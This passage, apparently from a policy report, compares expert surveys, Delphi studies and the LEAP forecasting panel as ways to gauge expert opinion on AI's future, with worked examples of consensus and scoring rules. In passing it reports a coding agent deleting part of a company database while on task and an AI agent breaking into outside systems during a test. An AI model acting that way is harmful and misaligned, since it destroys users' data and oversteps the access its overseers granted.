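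CFR's respondents mostly agreed on governance. More than 80% expected international rules on AI to be fragmented in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep pace. Almost 70% thought AI companies would gain the most leverage of any non-state actors. A finding like the one on fragmented rules is fairly safe to use despite the uneven sample, because the experts left out would have to hold very different views to overturn it.

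### How quickly a snapshot ages

AI researchers' expectations can change in less time than a government takes to write a strategy. Grace and colleagues ran similar surveys in 2016, 2022 and the autumn of 2023. Between the first two, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved only from 2061 to 2060. By the third, little more than a year later, it had moved to 2047. A core group that read the 2022 results when they came out could reasonably have concluded that such forecasts were stable.

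Some of the 2023 answers already look outdated. Respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. In September 2026, less than three years after the survey, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the one on the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. A 50% date around 2050 leaves some probability for 2026, so one early success doesn't refute the forecast, but it is no longer a sound basis for planning research policy.

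The opinions in a paper can be older than its publication date suggests. A journal published the 2023 survey in October 2025, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite that version. Data from a 2024 survey also exist. In July 2025, Grace replied to a forum question from AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024*, that the 2024 results "should be out soon". In January 2026, the blog of AI Impacts, the research group behind these surveys, listed an explanation of its methods and a reanalysis of the 2023 data, but no 2024 results.

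Even a quick survey can close just before events that might have changed its results. The national security survey closed on 15 July 2026. Six days later, OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into outside systems during a test. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, said in the Institute for Security and Technology's release that she was sure the summer's incidents would have influenced the results. She is probably right, but without a second round nobody can say how much the results would have changed, or whether people who already expected such incidents would have changed their answers at all.

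Experts' opinions about AI risk have changed more slowly than their predictions of when AI will reach particular capabilities. Grace and colleagues asked in both 2022 and 2023 how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median was 5% both times, and the means differed by half a percentage point. Median answers about whether AI would cause explosive technological progress had barely changed since 2016. The samples contained different people, so individuals may have changed their minds even though the medians were stable. A core group can still reasonably use a two-year-old survey to judge whether extinction is a fringe concern among researchers, but it should ask again about when a particular capability will arrive.

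### Reasons that a questionnaire leaves out

How a government should respond to CFR's 46–54 split could depend heavily on why respondents disagreed. If they disagree about whether the best AI will keep needing enormous computing power, officials could track training costs. If they only disagree about what "diffused" means, there may be little to investigate. Brandt and Segal mention both explanations in the full results, but in their shorter article they favour the first, describing two incompatible views of how AI will develop.

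They had to guess because nobody had asked the respondents. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, took 10 to 12 minutes and consisted mostly of sliders and tick boxes. After the slider on concentration, respondents rated their confidence but were not asked why they had chosen that position. The first optional box for reasons came later, for a different question that had them rank four possible futures by stability.

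The same problem affects the much larger survey of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outperform humans at all tasks, and others when machines could take over all occupations. The second group's date, 2116, was 69 years later than the first group's, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. The researchers list several possible causes, including differences in wording, but write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap". They also can't tell whether people called a scenario concerning because they thought it likely or because they thought it would be terrible. Another thousand respondents would have made the averages more precise, but would not have explained the gap or why people were concerned.

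Text boxes help to some extent. The 111 national security practitioners gave more than 1,000 open-ended answers, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sorted with help from language models and then read themselves. The answers show disagreement behind the widespread view that government is slow to adapt. One respondent thought leaders had focused so much on risk that they were holding back innovation. Another expected AI to become more powerful and dangerous sooner. Some wanted to win the technological competition, while others preferred to put resources into arms control.

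A remedy that takes less time would be to use the questionnaire to choose whom to interview. CFR's slider revealed two large camps, and if respondents had been able to tick a box agreeing to follow-up, its researchers could have called five people at each end. Ten half-hour calls would take five hours of experts' time, compared with the about 60 hours that the 362 respondents had already given at ten minutes each.

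## The case for repeated rounds with feedback

CFR's researchers could also have written to all their respondents again, shown each camp the other's reasons, and asked whether anyone wanted to change their answer. The Delphi method is designed to do this. Its advocates see it as a way to get some of the depth of a long discussion from a panel too large and scattered to hold one.

### How a Delphi study works

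The organisers send everyone the same questions, and each expert answers alone, usually with a rating or a number and a written reason. The organisers remove the names and send the panel a summary, such as a chart of all the ratings with the reasons people gave. In the next round, the experts answer the same questions again and may keep or change their answers. Organisers often ask experts whose answers are far from the middle to explain them. They stop after a set number of rounds, or when the answers stop changing, and report the panel's final answers and the reasons for them.

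Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at RAND, a US research organisation that then worked mainly for the air force. Their 1963 paper, *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts*, describes a study from about a decade earlier. Seven experts took the part of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the range was 167 to 360. Nobody ever found out whether the later answers were closer to the truth, and the same doubt applies to every Delphi study whose answers nobody can check.

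Advocates usually defend the procedure by comparing it with a meeting. A junior official may not want to contradict a famous computer scientist in person, but in a Delphi study neither knows whose comment they are reading. A good argument from one person can reach everybody without using up anyone else's speaking time. People can also change their minds without embarrassment. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) add that repeated rounds remove "artificial disagreement", where experts differ only because some misunderstood a definition or hadn't thought for long enough.

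### A Policy Delphi on European AI rules

Many policy questions have no correct answer for a panel to converge on. Murray Turoff proposed a version of the Delphi method for such questions in *The Design of a Policy Delphi* (1970). He assumed that a decision-maker wants to see all the options, with the best arguments for and against each, rather than have a panel make the decision. Respondents rate each option's desirability separately from its feasibility. A Policy Delphi can succeed even if it ends in disagreement, provided readers can see what the disagreement is about.

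A team at Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, ran one as the European Union was completing the AI Act, its main law on AI. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, report answers from 29 European experts over two rounds between April and June 2024. In the first round, respondents rated eight statements about the future from 1 to 5, once for how likely they were and once for how desirable. These are the average ratings for the six statements that respondents on balance wanted to come true:

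| Statement | Desirable | Likely |
|---|---|---|
| The world has strong AI treaties or governing bodies by 2030 | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| The EU creates new ways for citizens to take part, such as citizen panels | 4.14 | 2.82 |
| Public infrastructure and open-source systems are central to the EU's success | 3.95 | 3.09 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcement agency | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.70 | 3.10 |
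| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on ever larger AI models | 3.33 | 2.68 |

All six scored lower for likelihood than for desirability, but the statement that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up scored 4.18 for likelihood and 1.67 for desirability. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the experts saw the most desirable interventions as the least likely. The averages only partly support this, because severe restrictions on large models came last for likelihood but also last of the six for desirability.

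Asking for two ratings is still clearly better than asking for one. If respondents had rated only their support for global AI treaties, a low score could have meant either that they opposed treaties or that they thought treaties were hopeless, and a minister would want to know which. The OECD's core group had a similar worry about its "actionability" scores.

The second round focused on what the EU should do. Two thirds of respondents said that enough resources for enforcement were very important for keeping the AI Act up to date. Regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under a regulator's supervision, ranked last of six options, even though the EU has promoted them for this purpose. Eighty percent of respondents disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation. However, only one second-round respondent worked in industry, so this is weak evidence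 of how companies would react.

The rounds also helped the organisers find faults in their questionnaire. In one first-round question, some respondents treated a rating scale as a ranking, using each number only once, and the organisers left the results out of their analysis. Others complained that they couldn't rank options they considered equally important. The organisers dropped ranking questions from the second round.

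But this study can't show whether experts learned from one another. The second round asked new questions and gave only a general account of the first-round results. Twenty-two people answered the first round and 19 answered the second, but only 12 took part in both. Ojanen and colleagues say they left out the revision step because they wanted to explore as many policy options as possible and let new people join. That is reasonable for a Policy Delphi, but it makes the study much closer to two linked surveys than to Dalkey and Helmer's method.

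### The 272-expert study of AI risks

Saeri and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland kept the revision step but used a much larger panel of 272 experts from 37 countries. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, covering 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

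For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. Experts did this for a "business as usual" scenario, where governments and companies take no additional measures against AI risks, and again for one where governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

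The team turned each set of points into a single score. If $p_k$ is the probability an expert gives to level $k$, with 1 for negligible and 5 for catastrophic, the expected severity is

$$E=\sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k$$

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, the team's online chart, gives the example of an expert who puts 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% on the five levels. The score is 2.55. Another expert could reach 2.55 by putting 45% on minor harm and 55% on substantial harm, with no chance of catastrophe at all. It is therefore best to read the score alongside the probability of the top level. These are the five risks with the highest scores under business as usual:

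| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

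Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic measures, it stayed above 10% for five, including environmental harm and inequality, and was at least 5% for all 24. Experts considered AI users and the wider public most vulnerable to these risks. They assigned most responsibility for addressing the risks to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

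The results page for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* has the heading "18 of 24 risks have more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes". The paper more carefully describes the figures as averages of experts' beliefs. A minority can pull an average well above what most experts believe. If a fifth of the panel said 60% and everyone else said 5%, the average would be 16%, even though most of them gave a figure well below 10%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, so it would be wrong to introduce these numbers with "most experts think".

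The written reasons reveal a bigger problem, which is that "catastrophic" covered some fairly ordinary events. One expert argued that AI-assisted scams had already passed the threshold at $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. Another pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries would lose the same amount if they were out of work for a year, which could happen in a future that was good for most people. Many readers will take the word to mean something like a pandemic or a war. A survey that collected only ratings would have produced the same averages without showing that respondents were counting such different things. The study's feedback exposed this problem but couldn't fix it, because the scale has to stay the same for experts to revise their answers.

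Between rounds, experts saw charts of the panel's ratings, the anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments. A language model wrote some of the summaries. The experts clearly read some of this material. After one summary mentioned experts who thought AI systems had no goals of their own, a panellist described a coding agent that deleted part of a company's database while carrying out its task. The panellist argued that, whatever you call that, the agent was pursuing something its users didn't want.

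Some experts changed their answers after reading other experts' comments. One gave higher severity ratings for competition between developers, persuaded that it could lead them to cut corners on safety. Another decided that the companies deploying AI were mainly responsible for polluting the information ecosystem, because others had made clear that the damage happens at deployment. Other experts kept their ratings. One who thought everyone in the industry was highly vulnerable to false information wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating." Another still rated regulators as only minimally responsible for fraud, arguing that we don't hold judges responsible for crimes.

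The team chose these comments partly because they were clear and distinctive, so the comments can't show how common each reaction was. Saeri and colleagues don't report how much ratings changed between rounds, either in the results or in the supplement that explains their design decisions. That is a serious omission for a Delphi study. If the ratings hardly changed, the two extra rounds added little except more comments. If they changed a lot, readers need to know in which direction and whether the experts who changed their ratings had given reasons. The team has put its data online, so if the files include the earlier rounds, someone could calculate this quickly.

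The procedure may also have discouraged experts from changing their answers. When they opened a later round, their earlier answers were already filled in. This saved them time, but it also made keeping an answer easier than changing it. An unchanged answer could therefore mean that an expert still held the view or had been too busy to reconsider it.

### Consensus rules

Delphi organisers often report which questions reached consensus, using a rule they have to choose. For ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median and more than 60% to fall exactly on it. Suppose 50 experts rate a developer's responsibility from 1 to 5, and 32 choose 4, eight choose 5, seven choose 3 and three choose 2. The median is 4, with 47 ratings (94%) within one point of it and 32 (64%) exactly on it, so the question reaches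 consensus.

The paper isn't consistent about the second part, however. The methods section says more than 60%, the supplement on design decisions says more than 50%, and the notes to the charts mention only the 90% test. The difference can decide the result. In each of these examples, 50 experts give ratings with a median of 4, and 94% are within one point of it:

| Number choosing 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Exactly on the median | 90% test only | With more than 50% on the median | With more than 60% on the median |
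|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 32, 8 | 64% | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| 3, 7, 27, 13 | 54% | Consensus | Consensus | No consensus |
| 3, 13, 20, 14 | 40% | Consensus | No consensus | No consensus |

In the last row, experts are spread fairly evenly from "moderately" to "primarily" responsible. Calling that a consensus would mislead a government deciding whom to regulate.

The rule also affects one of the study's findings. Saeri and colleagues report that experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". A median of 5 on a five-point scale already means that more than half the panel chose 5, so requiring more than half to choose the median adds nothing there, whereas a question with a median of 3 can easily fail that requirement. The 90% test has the opposite bias, because it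 accepts three ratings around a median of 3 but only two around a median of 5. If the team used only the 90% test for this comparison, as the charts suggest, experts really did agree much more about the extreme cases. If it used the two-part rule, the requirement that more than half choose the median could account for some of the difference.

Ojanen and colleagues instead found the two neighbouring answers that together attracted the most people, and called the result high consensus at about 80%, medium at 70% and low at 60%. On the likelihood of strong global AI governance by 2030, one person chose 1, seven chose 2, eight chose 3, five chose 4 and one chose 5. That counted as low consensus that it was "neutral to unlikely". The same answers would have passed the 90% test, because 20 of the 22 were within one point of the median, but failed both two-part rules, because only 36% were on the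 median. A core group that commissions a Delphi study should choose its rule before seeing any answers and publish the full distribution so that readers can apply a different rule.

### RAND's panel on legal and policy measures

RAND has also used the method on AI policy. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 US experts to assess 11 kinds of measure over three rounds in January and February 2025. The panel considered the desirability and feasibility of most of them uncertain. The two most promising were voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors were the least promising. The experts thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

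This looks like the opposite of what the European panel said about self-regulation, but RAND's experts were also judging what could happen in the United States, so the two groups may not have disagreed much about what would be best. A core group that advises many governments, as the OECD's does, would have to separate experts' judgments of what would be best from their judgments of what could happen before comparing countries.

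In RAND's study, experts had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most measures by the last round. They may have learned from each other. For example, someone who knows how Congress works might have explained to the rest why a bill would fail. A single questionnaire would not have shown this change.

It could also result from experts dropping out. RAND's summary gives the number of experts who took part but not how many finished all three rounds, whereas Saeri and colleagues report that 214 of their 272 did. Suppose half of a panel of 24 rates feasibility at 4 and the other half at 2, for an average of 3. If six of those who chose 4 drop out, the average among the remaining 18 falls to 2.67, although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing the first and last answers of the people who completed every round would rule this out.

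The news is another possible explanation. Donald Trump became president again on 20 January 2025, during the study period, and revoked the previous administration's main executive order on AI the same day. Experts could well have lost faith in federal regulation that winter even if they hadn't read anything their fellow panellists wrote.

### Conformity and learning

Critics of Delphi have long argued that answers converge because people don't like to stand apart from the group, even an anonymous one. A chart of everyone's ratings shows where the majority is, and moving towards it takes much less effort than writing a defence. Convergence on its own can't settle the matter, as a little algebra shows. If $n$ experts give estimates $x_i$ with an average of $\bar{x}$, and the true answer is $T$, then

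$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-T)^2=(\bar{x}-T)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The left side is the average squared error of the individual experts. It equals the squared error of the panel's average plus the spread of opinion around that average. Suppose four experts estimate 10, 20, 30 and 60, and the truth is 20. Their average is 30. If each expert moves halfway towards the average, the new estimates are 20, 25, 30 and 45. The average squared error falls from 450 to 187.5, but the panel's average is still 30. A government that uses the average gains nothing, and the narrower range may make it too confident.

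Now suppose that only the expert who said 60 changes their estimate, lowering it to 30 after reading a comment that exposes a mistake. The panel's average falls to 22.5. Delphi improves a group's answer only if the people who are wrong revise their estimates more than the people who are right.

Experiments on questions with known answers suggest that this often happens. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed them in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi panels were more accurate than the plain average of answers from people who hadn't exchanged views in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. Because these studies compared the accuracy of whole groups, the result can't come merely from individuals' answers moving closer together. In a 1996 experiment,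 Rowe and Wright also found that the people who were most accurate at the start changed their answers the least.

The evidence has limits. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured ways of running a group. Many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, and the feedback was often only an average or a range. AI experts should know more about their subject than students know about general-knowledge topics, which might make them harder to sway. But firm knowledge is what lets a person with the right answer hold out against a majority, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about AI in 2030.

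The type of feedback seems to matter a good deal. In the 1996 experiment, people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only statistics, but their changes were usually for the better. This is roughly what you would expect if people feel pressured by statistics but learn from reasons. The result supports Saeri and colleagues' decision to circulate the panel's raw comments, though they also sent charts of the ratings.

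Conformity is harder to rule out on questions of value. In an early Delphi study on the goals of a school of education, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant (1970) deliberately misreported one result, telling respondents that the group had given a high rating to a goal it had rated low. In the next round, that goal scored well above average, although nobody had offered a new argument for it.

That experiment should worry anyone who uses a Delphi study to decide who should be responsible for AI risks. Saeri and colleagues themselves describe disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values, which more data would not resolve. No later event will show that regulators deserved a 5 rather than a 4, so nobody could detect a drift towards the majority by checking the experts' accuracy.

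The best reply to concerns about pressure to agree is to treat the first-round answers as a result, because respondents gave them before seeing anyone else's views. Organisers can publish these beside the final answers and ask anyone who changes their answer to say which comment persuaded them. A Policy Delphi avoids some of the pressure by telling people from the start that disagreement is welcome. None of this needs more respondents or rounds, although explaining each change would take people some extra time.

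With a large panel, organisers could also test for conformity directly by dividing respondents at random before the second round. They would send one group the comments and the chart of ratings, another only the comments, and a third only the questions again. Any change in the third group's ratings would come from second thoughts or the news. If the people who saw the chart moved further towards the majority than those who saw only the comments, the difference would probably be conformity. The lack of transparency in AI systems was rated by 163 experts, so each group would have had about 54 people, enough to detect a large effect but probably not a small one.

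## The case for a standing panel that makes scored forecasts

Delphi organisers normally disband their panel after two or three rounds and never learn which members were right. A standing panel keeps the same outside experts for years and asks them for forecasts that its organisers can check against what happens. The organisers can then tell a core group how the panel's opinions are changing and, eventually, whose opinions deserve more weight.

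Governments currently can't easily learn which experts forecast well or when experts change their minds. If two professors make opposite but vague predictions about office work, a minister can't tell five years later which of them to ask next time. If one professor changes their mind after a year, the minister probably won't hear about it.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe what they believe is the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel, LEAP, in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. In the first three survey waves, 339 experts answered at least once. They were 119 AI policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry and 68 economists. Most are people policymakers might well consult anyway.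 Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions for comparison.

Panelists get five or six forecasting questions about once a month, and the organisers plan to repeat some of them each year. Experts receive $2,000 for taking part for a full year, and the organisers also give prizes for accurate forecasts and good written reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. At that pace, a year of 12 surveys takes about nine hours, which few experts would spend on a single questionnaire.

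Each question comes with resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for determining the correct answer. One question in the first wave was about the best score any AI model would reach on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. Panelists saw that the record in April 2025 was 19%. They also saw that Epoch AI, the benchmark's developer, would supply the final figure, and that at least three outside specialists would advise if it couldn't. The criteria they saw also allowed for the organisers to adjust the score if a model had trained on the problems.

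Panelists usually give three numbers for quantities like this, as in Cooke's method, but they choose the low and high values so that the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below the low one and a 25% chance of exceeding the high one. The median expert forecast that generative AI would assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, with a 25% chance that the share would be 9% or less and a 25% chance that it would be more than 28%. Murphy and colleagues put the share in late 2024 at about 4%.

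Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, and the explanations can matter as much as the numbers. In the second wave, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. Some of those with low forecasts doubted that current AI could produce the new ideas required. Others pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, which made a 2027 or 2030 date almost impossible however good AI became. The two groups may have given the same number, but the solution that OpenAI published in September 2026 counts heavily against only the first group's argument.

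### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

A panelist who wants a prize or a reputation for boldness might be tempted to exaggerate. LEAP's organisers therefore use proper scoring rules, under which people do best, on average, by stating their true probability. For yes-or-no questions they use the Brier score. If $q$ is the reported probability, the penalty is $(1-q)^2$ when the event happens and $q^2$ when it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who really believes the probability is $p$ expects a penalty of

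$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The second term is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when $q=p$. Someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 when reporting 70% and 0.25 when reporting 90%.

An apparently reasonable alternative would be to penalise the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome, without squaring it. The table shows what would happen to the same forecaster, who believes 70%:

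| Reported probability | Brier penalty if it happens | Brier penalty if it doesn't | Expected Brier penalty | Expected penalty without squaring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the scoring rule doesn't square the errors, a forecaster's best strategy is to claim certainty. An organiser who used that rule would collect many forecasts of 0% and 100% and might conclude that the experts were very overconfident.

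A similar rule works for the three-number forecasts. Suppose a panelist reports $x$ as the value that the outcome has a probability $\alpha$ of falling below, and the outcome is $y$. The penalty is

$$\begin{cases}\alpha\,(y-x) & \text{if } y\ge x\\(1-\alpha)(x-y) & \text{if } y<x\end{cases}$$

For the lower value, $\alpha$ is 0.25. If a panelist gives 9% and the outcome is 13%, the penalty is 0.25 × 4 = 1. If the outcome is 5%, it is 0.75 × 4 = 3. Raising $x$ slightly reduces the penalty by $\alpha$ per point if the outcome is higher and increases it by $1-\alpha$ per point if the outcome is lower. The expected changes cancel when the panelist thinks the chance of a lower outcome is exactly $\alpha$, as the question requires.

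Prizes can undo the incentive to forecast honestly. Suppose 100 people all believe an event has a 70% chance of happening, and only the person with the lowest penalty on that question wins a prize. Anyone who reports 100% has a 70% chance of beating every honest forecaster, because they will do so if the event happens. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for top performers can encourage extreme forecasts, and they leave the full prize formula to later updates. Spreading the money over many questions and many winners would reduce the problem.

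### Disagreement and uncertainty

A wide range of forecasts could mean that experts disagree with one another, that each is unsure, or both. LEAP's three-number answers allow the researchers to separate these. They fit a smooth probability curve to each expert's answers, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and pool the curves. If all $n$ experts count equally and $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of their means, the variance of the pooled curve is

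$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sigma_i^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar{\mu})^2$$

The variance of the pooled forecast comes partly from the experts' own uncertainty and partly from their disagreement. If half of them expect 10% and half expect 30%, all with a standard deviation of 10 points, each source contributes 100 to the variance.

Murphy and colleagues reported in November 2025 that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. Even if a core group knew which expert to believe, it would therefore remove only about half the variation on average, because that expert would also be uncertain.

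The balance depends on how far ahead people are forecasting. For AI-assisted work hours, disagreement made up 35% of the variation in forecasts for 2025 but 47% for 2030, and the total standard deviation grew from 5.7 to 22 percentage points.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Variance depends heavily on extreme outcomes, but the organisers did not ask for estimates below the 25th percentile or above the 75th, so the fitted curves determine how the outer half of each expert's probability is distributed. Overconfident experts will also make their own uncertainty look smaller than it should. A policy paper should conclude little more than that the split is roughly half and half.

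LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, and the small differences between them were rarely statistically significant. In the OECD's threshold survey, by contrast, people from the private sector were much less supportive than others of using computing power to single out AI systems for scrutiny. That survey was about what regulators or others should do, while LEAP's questions are mostly about what will happen. A core group therefore probably needs a balance of sectors more for policy questions than for forecasts. LEAP's industry group also doesn't represent the heads of the leading AI companies, whose public predictions imply much faster progress than the median expert expects.

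### How views have moved

In the first wave, in summer 2025, panelists used the Technological Richter Scale to forecast how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. The forecaster Nate Silver devised the scale to rank inventions. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the question again in April and May 2026. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

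Asking the same people twice showed that 15% of participants had raised their forecast by more than a level and 11% had lowered theirs by more than a level. About a quarter had changed their minds substantially, but most of those changes cancelled out in the average. Two surveys of different people could have found similar averages, but would not have shown these individual changes. In the repeated surveys of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, analysts can trace such changes only for respondents they can match to earlier answers.

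Regular surveys also expose some mistakes quickly. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026. Soon after the survey closed, an OpenAI model scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

More recent waves have covered larger harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), also from the Institute, puts experts' median probability of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth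 of humanity within a five-year period at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

The institute also asked for conditional forecasts, which say what will happen if some stated event occurs. Here the condition was the pace of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at most things. The tenth wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, used the same approach for AI's benefits, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the results. These are median expert forecasts from the two waves:

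| Outcome | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

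Forecasters expected average life satisfaction to stay almost flat at either pace.

The institute's summary describes the rise in catastrophic risk as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the rise is about twelvefold for 2030, the date most relevant to a government now in office. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the pool of superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that an earlier summary lost the nuance of the full report. A core group should quote LEAP from the detailed results.

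### Questions that only the panel can settle

No official statistic will show that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived, so for questions like this, LEAP's organisers ask panelists to predict what the panel itself will say later. In spring 2026 they asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI existed. They defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a top-10% professional at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, if it happened, a median date of 2050.

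When the date in such a question arrives, the organisers plan to ask panelists for their best estimate of how things stand, which they call a "nowcast". They will then score the old forecasts against the combined answer, treating it as the truth. They are also considering scoring people without waiting for that date, by comparing each person's forecast with those of other participants.

One objection is that this rewards people for predicting their colleagues. An economist who is sure that AI will meet the definition by 2040, but expects most panelists to deny it until 2060, would score better by answering 2060. Readers may then mistake 2060 for the economist's own view of the technology. A dispute of this kind has already arisen over how the institute reported its question about slow and rapid progress. The forum writer titotal set out the dispute in *Explaining a subtle but important error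 in the LEAP survey*, and it led the institute to revise its wording.

Dropouts are a problem here too, as in RAND's study. If enough sceptics left, the panel could declare that AGI exists for that reason alone. It is also unclear whether the panel will still exist in 2100, when the average expert from the first wave, who was 37 at the time, would be 112.

In the method's defence, judging the present is much easier than forecasting, so experts in 2030 should be able to describe 2030 fairly well. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar combined expert estimates proved accurate in hindsight. Without such a method, LEAP could ask only about things that somebody already measures. Using the panel as judge seems reasonable for dates a few years away. But for 2050 and beyond, the prospect of a score can hardly influence anyone's answer, so those forecasts are best read as considered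 opinions.

### Objections to relying on scored forecasts

A precise question can miss what policymakers care about. In the ninth wave, experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. A panelist who had confidently predicted government intervention gets no credit for it, although many ministers would say the panelist was right.

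Even carefully worded questions sometimes mean different things to different forecasters. The organisers dropped a question about how much American schoolchildren would use AI teaching tools in class because forecasters had understood it in opposite ways.

Scoring also gives forecasters the least incentive to report their true beliefs when the stakes are highest. Someone who believes a catastrophe has a 1% chance but reports 0% adds only 0.0001 to their expected Brier penalty, one four-hundredth of what they would add by reporting 90% when they believe 70%. LEAP's organisers adjust scores for the difficulty of each question, which may increase the penalty somewhat. But if no catastrophe happens, the person who said 0% still gets the best possible score. At most one of the progress scenarios can come true, so nobody can ever score the forecasts that depended on the others.

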